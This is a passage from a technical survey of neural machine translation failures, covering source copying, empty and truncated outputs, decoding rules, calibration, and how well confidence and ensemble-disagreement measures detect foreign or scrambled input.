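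Multiplying the first two rows gives about 1.6 wrongly copied words per 100 for the model trained from scratch and 3.0 for the pre-trained one. Most of the extra errors were in proper nouns and titles. For example, the pre-trained model left "Marshal" in English where the German reference had "Feldmarschall". Pre-training still improved translation overall, by 1.1 BLEU. The two models also differed in batch size and other settings, so the final gap may not be due to pre-training alone, but the 89% at step 100 is hard to explain any other way.

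The copying penalty in the last column is applied during the search. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every token that occurs in the source, except punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, by 0.7. If a copied word has a probability of 0.5 and its translation 0.4, the copy drops to 0.35 and the translation becomes more probable. A name with a probability of 0.95 drops to 0.67 and is still the most probable token. When a sentence is copied in full, each token loses 0.36 from its log-probability, so an average of −0.05, which would beat almost any translation, becomes −0.41.

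The penalty barely slows translation (607 tokens per second instead of 612), but its best setting depends on the text. In a separate German–English test on IT documents, where much of the text has to stay as it is, Liu and colleagues got their best results with a factor of 1.2, which rewards copying.

### Transformers and large language models

The 2018 experiments used network designs that few developers would choose today. Their central result does hold for transformers. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers on data in which 0.1% to 50% of the pairs were copies. With about 10% copies in training, beam search at a width of 5 produced about 50% copies. (They define a copy as output that shares more than 90% of its words with "the reference", presumably meaning the source.)

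They then changed only the search method, replacing beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding. This draws a pool of random translations, here 100, compares each with all the others, and picks the one most similar to the rest on average. It cut the share of copies in the output from about 50% to below 10%. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, it beat beam search by a wide margin, more than 10 BLEU for Arabic–German. This agrees with Ott and colleagues' sampling result that the model itself copied at a moderate rate and that searching for the most probable output increased the copying.

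The method works only if copies are a small enough share of the pool. Suppose two copies have a similarity of 1, two translations 0.5, and a copy and a translation 0.1. With 10 copies among 100 samples, a copy averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and a translation 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the method chooses a translation. With 40 copies, a copy averages 0.46 and a translation 0.34, so it chooses a copy. Müller and Sennrich concede that the set-up is artificial, since copies are easy to remove from training data.

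In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) also trained transformers with added copies, in amounts equal to 10% to 50% of a clean set of a million English–French pairs. Their remedy ignores a target token during training if the model has put nearly all its probability on some other token. If a target token has probability 0.01 and the other 0.99 is spread over thousands of tokens, the model is uncertain about what comes next, and the distance between its prediction and the target is about 0.99. If the 0.99 is on a single token, the distance is 1.40, and the target is probably an error. The ordinary loss is 4.6 in both cases. With noisy data, the remedy gained more than 2 BLEU over standard training. For copies, it would presumably act mainly on the first few tokens, because after those the model gives the rest of the copy high probability.

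There is little evidence about the large language models that now do much of the translating. The copying experiments do not appear to have been repeated on any model from 2025 or 2026, and studies of noisy data in general disagree. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) used a quality score to cut its Chinese training pairs from 33.9 to 25 million and its Indonesian pairs from 54.1 to 15.6 million, and concluded that language models at this scale are "quite resilient to noisy data". *ReMova* (2026) fine-tuned existing models for English–Belarusian on cleaned and uncleaned data, and found that cleaning helped the language models more than it helped NLLB, a conventional encoder–decoder translator. The gain was 2.0 BLEU for NLLB, 3.6 for Gemma-4 and 4.4 for TranslateGemma. On conversational text, Gemma-4 did worse after fine-tuning on the uncleaned data than when it was given three examples in the prompt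 instead. Neither study reports the effect of copies separately.

The closest recent experiment, in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), replaced 20% to 40% of the French targets with unrelated French sentences. At 40%, Llama-2 fell only from 51.95 to 50.37 BLEU and Qwen2 from 44.80 to 42.68. GPT-2, a much older model that could hardly translate to begin with, fell from 5.08 to 1.84.

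A model that tolerates mismatched pairs may still be very vulnerable to copies. An unrelated target gives the model no rule to learn, so errors of this kind largely cancel out, but copying is a rule and a very easy one to learn. In Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, adding a set of mismatched pairs as large as the clean corpus lowered BLEU by 1.9, while adding the same number of German sentences paired with copies of themselves lowered it by 24.0.

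## Why a copy or a shortened sentence can be the most probable output

A translation model may rank a copy above a correct translation because it was badly trained, but a well-trained model can do this too. Ott and colleagues pointed out that if copying is more common in the data than any single good translation, even a model that matches the data perfectly will return the copy.

### Many translations, one copy

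Most sentences have many good translations. The English–French training data contains "(The President cut off the speaker)" almost 800 times, with 36 different French translations, and a long sentence can have thousands of possible translations. The model divides the probability of translating a sentence among all its translations, but assigns the probability of copying it exactly to a single output.

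Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, worked out how little noise this takes. Suppose a sentence has N equally probable good translations and M equally probable bad outputs, and the data contains a bad output with probability ε. Each bad output then has probability ε/M and each good one (1 − ε)/N, so the bad ones come first when

ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

A sentence has only one exact copy, so the number of bad outputs, M, is 1. If the sentence has 20 good translations, copies must make up more than 4.8% of the data for the copy to be the most probable output, but if it has 1,000, just over 0.1% is enough. Yoshida and colleagues also consider a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ possible wordings and ten bad outputs, where the threshold falls to a fraction of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

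Some real translations of a sentence are more probable than others. "Guten Morgen" nearly always becomes "Good morning", so a copy would have to be extremely common to be the more probable output. But for longer sentences, trained models spread their probability thinly across many outputs. When Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 random translations per sentence from their English–French model, the samples covered only 24.9% of its probability on average.

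The model spreads its probability too thinly across possible translations. Two human translations of the same sentence into French had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, while two random samples from the model scored 28.6. Giving probability to odd wordings leaves less for ordinary ones, and Ott and colleagues suspect that this makes copies more prominent.

### A worked example

A copy can be more probable than the best translation even though its first token is unlikely. In a made-up example that follows the pattern Ott and colleagues measured, the first token of the copy has probability 0.01 and each later token has 0.995, while every token of the best translation has 0.75.

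| Length in tokens | Probability of the copy | Probability of the best translation | Copy, average per token | Translation, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0098 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.0096 | 0.056 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0.0092 | 0.0075 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.0091 | 0.0032 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.0082 | 0.00001 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The averages are geometric means, which correspond to the average log-probability. The copy overtakes the translation at 17 tokens. At 20 tokens it is almost three times as probable, although the model would produce it in fewer than one in a hundred random samples. The copy can be the most probable output even when correct translations share nearly all the remaining probability, as long as no single translation has a probability above 0.0091.

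In this case, a confidence check would wrongly rate the copy as safer than the translation. At 20 tokens, the copy has an average log-probability of −0.235 and the translation −0.288, and the gap widens as sentences get longer.

Dividing by length does not help, because the copy is about as long as the translation. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with a model that repeats its input with probability only one in a billion. If the first copied token in the example had that probability, the copy would still be more probable than the translation at a length of 74 tokens.

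### Why the beam width matters

In this example, greedy decoding takes the translation's first token at 0.75 over the copy's at 0.01, so it never enters the copy.

Whether beam search keeps the copy depends on how the copy ranks among the partial outputs. Suppose that each step of a translation offers two alternatives to the 0.75 token, which split the remaining probability equally. The copy then ranks 4th after one token, 10th after two and 20th after three. A beam of 4 drops it at the second step, and a beam of 10 drops it at the third.

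A beam of 20 is just wide enough to keep the copy. The copy drops to 20th place again at the ninth token, but after that only one partial translation is ahead of it, and from the seventeenth token on there is none. With these numbers, widening the beam from 19 to 20 changes the output from a correct translation to the copy. Real sentences vary much more than this, so the share of copies rises gradually as the beam gets wider.

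### Shortened and empty outputs

An omission becomes probable in a different way, because its probability is a product of fewer factors. For the German sentence about the train to Bern, the full translation and the shortened one both begin "The train to Bern is not running today", but the full one needs eight more words, "because there is a tree on the tracks". If each of these words has a probability of 0.75, together they multiply the probability of the full translation by about 0.10. If the model assigns a probability above 0.10 to ending the sentence after "today", the shortened output is more probable. For a missing clause of sixteen words, a probability just over 0.01 would be enough.

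The extreme case is an empty output, whose probability is simply that of the end-of-sentence token in first position. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable output and measured how often that output was empty. Every added token lowers an output's probability, so the search can discard a partial output as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete output found so far.

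Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a standard transformer's most probable output for each of 2,169 English–German test sentences. That output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. A larger transformer still had an empty best output for 25.8%. The exact search scored 2.1 BLEU with the standard transformer, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search was usable because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

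Banning the empty output doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the best outputs were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Yoshida and colleagues show something similar for single sentences, by searching for the most probable output of each length. One of their examples is a Chinese headline about a bomb in a Thai tourist area that killed four people:

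| Most probable output of its length | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | −7.91 | −7.91 |
| Four people died | 4 | −9.22 | −2.31 |
| In Thailand, four people died. | 8 | −10.37 | −1.30 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 12 | −9.60 | −0.80 |

The empty output has the highest total probability and "Four people died" the second highest, both above the only complete translation. Averaging per token reverses the order. A confidence check based on the average would easily catch the empty output, so it is much better at detecting extreme omissions than copies.

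### Where the empty outputs come from

Faulty data can't explain all of this. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) trained models on data with no empty targets. With a beam size of 512, about half of the outputs between German and English were still empty, compared with only 1% to 3% between Chinese and Japanese.

They found two causes. The first is label smoothing, a common technique that keeps models from becoming too certain by training them to give the correct token a probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1. In their German–English model, it lowered the average log-probability of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51, which lowers the score of a twenty-word translation from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty output scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it beat the translation only when smoothing was used.

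The second cause is the end-of-sentence token. All target sentences end with the same token, and the model represents it by the same vector at every position. The token therefore keeps some probability even in first position, where it never occurs in training. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with 512 separate tokens, one for each target length, the share of empty German–English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

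Yoshida and colleagues add that the empty output's probability falls as the source gets longer, but far more slowly than the probability of any single translation. The number of good answers seems to matter in language models too. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and the exceptions were mostly factual questions with one right answer. Many of the non-empty answers repeated the prompt. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the most probable answer was empty far less often (16% and 7.7%).

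### Why the score cannot register missing words

The product formula has one factor for each token the model wrote and none for text it left out. Omitting "weil ein Baum auf den Gleisen liegt" therefore removes eight factors and adds no penalty for the lost meaning.

Some older statistical systems penalized translations that left out source words. Shi and colleagues describe an early IBM model that gave every source word a probability of producing no target words, one, two and so on. An empty translation of a 21-word sentence would have required all 21 words to produce nothing, which was improbable for most of them. Phrase-based systems could not stop until they had translated every phrase of the source.

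When a neural translator omits a clause, its confidence can fall only at the point where the output ends early or skips ahead. If the training data often omits this kind of clause, even that fall is small, and Ott and colleagues list partial translations among the usual faults of web data. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to ending the sentence after "today", 0.5 to continuing with "because", and 0.75 to every other word. If it is certain of the full translation's ending, the shortened output has an average log-probability of −0.33 per token and the full translation −0.29. Ordinary sentences differ by more than that, so no sensible threshold would separate the two.

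### Is the model at fault, or the rule for choosing?

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the highest-scoring output, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The empty outputs are model errors by this definition, and Stahlberg and Byrne call them a "massive failure" of neural models.

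Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem instead to the decision rule of returning the most probable output, called the mode. Following this rule is called MAP decoding. They trained translation models between English and German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. Depending on the language pair and the text, 3% to 33% of the sentences had at least one empty translation, and those sentences had an average of only 1.2 among the 1,000. The samples resembled human translations more closely in length and word choice than the beam search outputs did.

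For test sentences in the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples only 5% to 8% of the time. Eikema and Aziz conclude that when so many outputs have tiny probabilities, which one comes first is more or less arbitrary and reveals little about the model. In *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, Aziz and Eikema (2025) describe the model as predicting which outputs are possible and the decoding algorithm as choosing among them.

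Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample most similar to the others. They compared it with beam search on METEOR, another score that compares output with a reference. With 30 samples, it scored higher than beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets (26.0 to 24.3) but lower on the German ones (34.4 to 37.1).

Yoshida and colleagues agree that a bad top output doesn't prove that the model is bad, but they would keep searching for the most probable output and rule out known failures first. When they fixed the length at up to 12 tokens, the best Chinese–English outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant, provided the length left enough room for a sentence. They also point out that random sampling has a weakness of its own. Suppose a model has learned from 100-word stories in which one word in ten is misspelled. A random sample will contain about ten misspellings,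 and only one in 38,000 will have none, yet the most probable story has no misspellings at all. (They give the chance of a clean sample as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled.)

The end-token experiment is another problem for Eikema and Aziz's argument. Shi and colleagues removed nearly all the empty outputs by changing the training, without changing the decision rule. Their training data had no empty targets, so even a probability of one in ten thousand for an empty output was too high.

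Minimum Bayes risk decoding doesn't reliably prevent omissions either. Müller and Sennrich found that it inherits the length bias of the similarity measure it uses. Their German–French reference translations averaged 20.2 tokens, while the outputs averaged between 18.0 and 20.9, depending on the measure.

In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) offers a more general explanation, arguing that any model meant to handle sentences it has never seen must spread its probability widely. The most probable output can then be good, but there is no reason to expect it to be.

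Copying and empty output probably have different explanations. A copy can be the most probable output even when the model has learned its data exactly, so the data and the decision rule are enough to explain it. The empty outputs that Shi and colleagues studied began with a small error in the model, which the decision rule turned into a total failure.

The dispute matters less for a confidence check. A better decision rule returns fewer copies, but the model still assigns a probability close to 1 to almost every token in those copies, so their average token probability is high and the check can miss them.

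### Calibrated, confident and correct

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Ott and colleagues tested their English–French model for a similar kind of calibration. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of 200 beam search outputs and checked how often the human reference was among them. The total probabilities closely matched how often the reference appeared, so the model was well calibrated for sets of outputs.

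Even a perfectly calibrated model can be confident in a wrong output. In the worked example, the model gives the copy a probability of 0.0091, which is perfectly calibrated if 0.91% of comparable training targets are copies. The model is also confident in the copy, with an average probability of 0.79 per token, yet the copy is wrong every time. The 0.79 measures how predictable each token is given the ones before it, not the chance that the translation is correct.

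Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every day is calibrated but useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that a model that gives every possible text the same probability passes its calibration test. The test takes the outputs to which the model gives a probability above a set threshold, and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the data.

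### What theory says about errors in the training data

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, such as a wrong birthday, which is a wider meaning than output detached from a source sentence. Their main result links writing to judging. Take a mixture of half valid outputs and half random errors, and call an output valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. This is much like the threshold check on a translator. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

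error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the check − (number of valid outputs / number of possible errors) − δ

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ, the gap in the calibration test, is usually small after ordinary cross-entropy training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. If the check can't separate valid outputs from errors, a calibrated model has to produce errors. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, they conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

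The theorem assumes training data without errors, so it does not directly cover copies. Kalai and colleagues mention faulty data under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and expect it to raise error rates further, but they do not analyze it formally. The theorem also does not cover the ranking problem. Its check is tested on errors drawn at random from all possible errors, and the copy is one of a vast number, so a check that always accepted copies would score almost as well as one that never did.

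It is also doubtful how much of the theory carries over to translation. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Much of translation is systematic, so the lower bound on errors probably matters mainly for rare names and terms. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier bound makes errors unavoidable only if the facts missing from the training data have a greater total probability than an error term in the formula.

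*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats hallucination as a form of miscalibration, which it defines as a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. Kalai and colleagues compare the model with its training data instead, and this difference in definitions explains why the paper appears to contradict their theory. A translation model trained on a corpus with 1% copies can be well calibrated to that corpus and still be badly calibrated to reality. A threshold check needs confidence that matches reality, which cross-entropy training on that corpus does not provide.

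The theory also applies only to base models, before further training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Further training can remove some errors learned from faulty data, such as common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues do not examine whether it removes copying.

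## Tests with foreign-language and scrambled input: when confidence ranks failures as safe

Malinin and Gales tested whether uncertainty can reveal input unlike the training data. They took models that translate English into German or French and gave them scrambled English as well as text in French and German. The scrambled English was easy to detect. When the input was French or German, the models tended to copy it, and they were usually more confident in their output than when they translated normal English.

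### Ten models and four kinds of unfamiliar input

For each language pair, Malinin and Gales trained ten large transformers on the same data, 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 40.8 million for French. The models in each group, or ensemble, differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. To translate, the ensemble averages the ten models' probabilities for each next token, and beam search with a width of 5 uses these averages to choose a translation.

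The normal input was 3,003 English news sentences. The four kinds of unfamiliar input were transcripts of English audiobooks, the news sentences with their tokens shuffled, and French and German sentences from the same news test collection. For the ROC-AUC, the unfamiliar sentences count as bad cases and the normal ones as good cases.

### Total uncertainty and disagreement

The combined prediction of ten models can be uncertain for two reasons. Each model may spread its probability over several wordings, because most sentences can be translated in more than one way. Or each may give high probability to a different answer, because the training data did not determine which is right. Malinin and Gales call the second kind knowledge uncertainty and wanted measures that distinguish it from the first.

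Let P_m(w) be the probability that model m gives to token w, and P(w) the average over all the models. For a single token, the three main measures are:

Total uncertainty: H = − Σ P(w) ln P(w)

Mutual information: I = H − average over models of [− Σ P_m(w) ln P_m(w)]

Reverse mutual information: R = average over models of [Σ P(w) ln (P(w) / P_m(w))]

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual models, leaving only the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement. Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales introduced, measures how badly the individual models predict what the group predicts. It is large when some models give almost no probability to a token that is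 likely under others.

With a vocabulary of just two tokens, A and B, the measures work out as follows:

| Predictions of the ten models | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give A 0.98 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| All give A 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Five give A 0.98, five give B 0.98 | 0.693 | 0.595 | 1.273 |

Total uncertainty is the same in the last two rows, although the models agree completely in one and contradict each other in the other.

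Total uncertainty can make a copy look safer than an ordinary translation, while reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement between the models, makes it look more suspicious. Suppose five of the ten models give a copied token a probability of 0.999 and the other five give it 0.95. Total uncertainty is then 0.119 and reverse mutual information is 0.033. In an ordinary translation, all ten models might give one word a probability of 0.6 and a synonym 0.4. Total uncertainty is then 0.673, but reverse mutual information is zero because the models agree.

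Computing the uncertainty measures exactly for whole sentences would require summing over every possible output, so Malinin and Gales estimated them from the outputs that beam search found. One version averages the token measures along each output, and the other uses only the probabilities of whole outputs. With just the best output, the second version's total uncertainty is the ensemble's confidence with the sign reversed.

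### Foreign input looked safer than normal English

The scores below are ROC-AUC percentages. The ranges for total uncertainty cover both versions, one computed from a single output and the other from five. For the two disagreement measures, the table gives the best result.

| Models | Input | Confidence in the best output | Total uncertainty, range | Mutual information, best | Reverse mutual information, best |
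|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Audiobook transcripts | 71.8 | 65.7–74.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| English–German | Scrambled English | 82.7 | 82.2–82.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| English–German | German | 28.7 | 28.7–40.8 | 76.1 | 89.2 |
| English–German | French | 18.5 | 18.5–27.1 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| English–French | Audiobook transcripts | 77.3 | 64.1–79.2 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| English–French | Scrambled English | 91.6 | 91.6–93.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
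| English–French | French | 33.4 | 33.4–57.2 | 88.1 | 94.8 |
| English–French | German | 6.9 | 6.9–14.5 | 38.9 | 67.8 |

Confidence did worst on German input to the English–French models, where it scored 6.9%. This means that if you pick one German and one English sentence at random, the models are less confident about the German one only about 7 times in 100. A reviewer who started with the least confident outputs would reach most of the German ones last.

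Malinin and Gales inspected the outputs and found that the ensemble was copying its input with high confidence. A model can do this when it has learned that copying, once started, nearly always continues. They don't report how many outputs were copies.

No single threshold on confidence can handle both German input and scrambled English. Flagging the most confident outputs instead of the least confident would raise the score for German input from 6.9% to 93.1%, but it would lower the score for scrambled English from 91.6% to 8.4%.

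Copying is less serious when an English–German system is given German input, because a user who pastes in German by mistake still gets text in the target language. It is a serious failure when an English–German model copies French or an English–French model copies German, because the user did not ask for output in that language. Confidence scored worst on these failures in both ensembles.

The English–French models were trained to produce French, but German is new to them. Malinin and Gales suggest that the models' tendency to copy an unfamiliar language may be so strong that their predictions no longer differ. Even mutual information scored only 38.9% on German.

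### Why the runner-up outputs matter

The 67.8% for German input also depends on including the alternatives in the beam. With the best output alone, reverse mutual information scored 39.2% or 40.4%, depending on the version, which is worse than guessing. All ten models can be equally sure of a copy and still disagree about the alternatives.

Malinin and Gales had to give those alternatives more weight to make use of them. Weighting by probability puts almost all the weight on the top output, so they first raised each probability to the power 1/10. If one output is 22,000 times as probable as another, this adjustment raises the second output's weight from below 0.01% to about 27%. They explored different settings on these same detection tests, so the best scores may be slightly inflated.

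The results also depend on how the models are combined. An alternative to averaging token by token is to average the probabilities of whole sentences. For French input to the English–German models, this barely changes the best score for reverse mutual information (from 79.6% to 80.7%), but it cuts the best score for mutual information from 65.2% to 23.4%. A developer who chose the wrong measure of disagreement could end up with a check as misleading as confidence.

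This problem did not appear in speech recognition. Malinin and Gales gave French recordings to six English recognisers, and total uncertainty scored at least 99.7% at detecting them. A recogniser cannot copy, because its input is sound and its output is text. The result is consistent with the idea that copying causes the problem in translation, although a recording also contains much more information for a model to use, such as the speaker's voice and background noise.

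### Forcing the models to score a given text

A more direct test separates the effect of foreign input from that of copying. Malinin and Gales skipped the search, gave the models a fixed output, and measured the probability of each token. They compared these probabilities with those of human translations of normal English sentences. Reverse mutual information here refers to the token-by-token version.

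| Models | Source | Forced output | Confidence | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | German | English translation | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| English–German | German | Copy of the German | 11.3 | 67.1 |
| English–German | English | Copy of the English | 58.3 | 82.7 |
| English–French | French | English translation | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| English–French | French | Copy of the French | 12.3 | 80.0 |
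| English–French | English | Copy of the English | 40.5 | 87.4 |

The first two rows use the same German sentences and the same models, and differ only in the output. This difference lowers the score of confidence from 98.9% to 11.3%, so the models are confident because the output is a copy, not simply because the input is German.

Malinin and Gales conclude that without copying, unfamiliar sentences would be as easy to detect in translation as in speech recognition, but their test doesn't quite show that. These models learn to write English only when they copy, so a low probability for the forced English translations is expected. Giving the English–German models French input and scoring the German translation they produce, good or bad, would be closer to real use, but the published results do not include this.

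Comparing copies with human translations also makes the copies look safer, because human translations are not the outputs to which the models assign the highest probability. The English–German ensemble gave the human translations' tokens an average log-probability of −1.33, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.26, so a copy can score higher without being especially probable. But copies also looked safe next to the models' own translations in the first experiment, so the conclusion about copying doesn't depend on the comparison with human translations.

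Malinin and Gales's figures show that the effect is more severe for copies in the target language than for copies in the source language, although they write the opposite. With the English–German models, copied German scored 11.3% and copied English 58.3%. The English–French results follow the same pattern.

### The effect of length normalisation

All the scores so far use averages per token. Malinin and Gales also tried totals for the whole sentence with the English–German models, using all five outputs:

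| Input | Total uncertainty, per token | Total uncertainty, whole sentence | Reverse mutual information, per token | Reverse mutual information, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled English | 82.7 | 68.7 | 96.5 | 92.1 |
| German | 34.9 | 37.1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| French | 21.7 | 50.9 | 79.6 | 87.7 |

Totals do worse than averages on scrambled English but much better on French. Malinin and Gales suggest that the models are likely to disagree sharply about at least one token in a long copied sentence, and that averaging hides this. In the two-token example, a sharp disagreement had a reverse mutual information of 1.273. Averaged with 29 other tokens that cause no disagreement, it falls to 0.04.

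Another, simpler explanation is that totals make longer sentences look more uncertain. The French test sentences average 32.1 words, the German 28.2 and the English 27.0, which would help explain why French gained so much from the change and German hardly at all. If so, part of the improvement on French comes from measuring length, and a short French sentence would still be missed. Even with the gain, total uncertainty based on the outputs' probabilities, as in the table, only reached the level of guessing, while the version built from the token measures rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

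### Ranking ordinary translations

For normal English input, the ranking of the measures reverses. Malinin and Gales sorted the translations from most to least uncertain, replaced them one by one with human translations, and recorded how quickly the average sentence BLEU rose. They report the result on a scale where 0 means no better than a random order and 100 means the best possible order.

Confidence in the best output scored 45.8 for English–German and 39.0 for English–French, while the best measure of disagreement scored 28.9 and 32.4. This would make sense if most ordinary errors occur in sentences that are hard for any model to translate. All ten models can be similarly uncertain about such a sentence, and mutual information then subtracts this shared uncertainty, which would have been useful for predicting errors.

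None of these scores is high, partly because BLEU gives low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. Still, a developer who replaced confidence with disagreement would detect more foreign input but rank everyday translations less accurately. Confidence is useful on familiar input, so there is a case for computing both.

### Dutch input to a German–English model

An earlier experiment seems to contradict part of this. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) gave 3,000 Dutch sentences to a transformer trained on 4.6 million German–English pairs. Dutch shares many words with German, so the input could pass for German to someone who speaks neither language.

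They used one model instead of ten. Dropout is a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Xiao and colleagues left it on during translation, so every run used a slightly different network. They translated each sentence ten times and measured how much the outputs differed, with a score called BLEUVar:

BLEUVar = average over pairs of outputs of (1 − BLEU)²

On a BLEU scale of 0 to 1, two outputs with a BLEU of 0.6 against each other contribute 0.16, and two with a BLEU of 0.25 contribute 0.56. For outputs of 21 to 30 words, Xiao and colleagues found an average of 0.16 for German input and 0.56 for Dutch. In every length group, the German average was below 0.28 and the Dutch average was above 0.47.

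In a mixture of German and Dutch, the scores formed two clusters, one for each language. When Xiao and colleagues discarded the most uncertain sentences, the remaining translations were much better if uncertainty was measured by BLEUVar rather than by confidence. They published histograms and curves but no ROC-AUC, so the result can't be compared directly with later ones. They chose Dutch as an extreme case of unfamiliar input, not to propose a way of detecting languages, which a language classifier does with less computation.

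Malinin and Gales tried the same measure on their English–German ensemble, using ten separately trained models instead of ten dropout runs. It scored 80.8% on scrambled English but only 46.8% on French and 36.1% on German.

The difference probably comes from the outputs. The Dutch sentences came out garbled, with strings such as "rivalrivalrival", and the garbling varied from run to run. If ten models copy a sentence perfectly, their outputs are identical and BLEUVar is zero, the safest possible value. Mutual information and reverse mutual information compare probabilities instead of finished texts, so they can detect disagreement even when the models write exactly the same thing.

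It is unclear why Dutch led to garbled text and French to copies. The two groups used different training data and translated in opposite directions, one into English and the other out of it. Comparing several outputs works as a check for failures that vary from run to run.

### A later test with pre-trained models

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, repeated the test with mBART, the network whose pre-training encourages copying. They fine-tuned five English–German and five English–Russian models and gave them French and scrambled English. They also tried a method that needs only one model and doesn't use the output.

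This method measures how far a source sentence is from the training data. The average of the encoder's vectors, called h, stands for the whole sentence. From the training sentences, one computes the mean of these averages, μ, and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. The score, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The distance gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the training sentences vary little. If h is 2 units from the mean in a direction with a variance of 4, the distance is 2²/4 = 1. In a direction with a variance of 0.25, the same 2 units give 2²/0.25 = 16.

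| Check (ROC-AUC, %) | English–German, French input | English–German, scrambled English | English–Russian, French input | English–Russian, scrambled English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the best output | 33 | 55 | 88 | 88 |
| BLEUVar | 49 | 54 | 76 | 78 |
| Reverse mutual information, range of four versions | 42–86 | 53–77 | 45–65 | 41–82 |
| Distance from the training data | 92 | 100 | 74 | 95 |

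Confidence again ranked failures as safe when the English–German models were given French input. Scrambled English was also hard to detect, although it had been easy to detect with models trained from scratch. Vazhentsev and colleagues print examples that suggest why, including a scrambled sentence that the model copied word for word with high confidence. Copying therefore isn't limited to foreign-language input. The distance measure avoided the problem because it depends only on the source text.

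With the English–Russian models, however, confidence beat the distance measure on French input by 88% to 74%. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't explain this. One plausible reason is the alphabet, since a model trained to write Cyrillic is unlikely to continue in French. The larger training set (62 million pairs, compared with 5.9 million for German) is a less likely reason, because Malinin and Gales's English–French models copied strongly after training on 40.8 million.

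The results for reverse mutual information were less encouraging than the earlier ones. The version based on the probabilities of whole outputs, which had previously worked best on French input, now scored 42%, and a token-by-token version scored 86%. When the models were averaged in the usual way, the token-by-token scores of mutual information and reverse mutual information were identical in all eight tests. This can happen when models barely differ, because the two measures are then almost equal. All five models started from the same pre-trained network, while the ten earlier ones had each started from random parameters. A group of fine-tuned models may not be diverse enough for disagreement to be a reliable check.

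### Unfamiliar input and bad output are different things

All these tests measure how well unfamiliar input is detected, but a user needs to know whether the translation is good. In the mBART test, the English–German model translated the French phrase "Du chant classique pour adolescents" (classical singing for teenagers) as "Klassisches Gesang für Jugendliche", which is right except for the ending of the adjective. The phrase scored 0.99 on the distance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, while a French sentence that the same model had copied in full scored 0.97. A check based on distance would therefore reject the nearly correct translation along with the copy.

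On average, though, unfamiliar input led to much worse output. The English–German models scored 30.9 BLEU on normal news, 11.0 on Reddit comments and 8.6 on scrambled English. But *RainProof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2023) found that detectors of unfamiliar input can filter out sentences that a model handles well and keep others that it handles badly.

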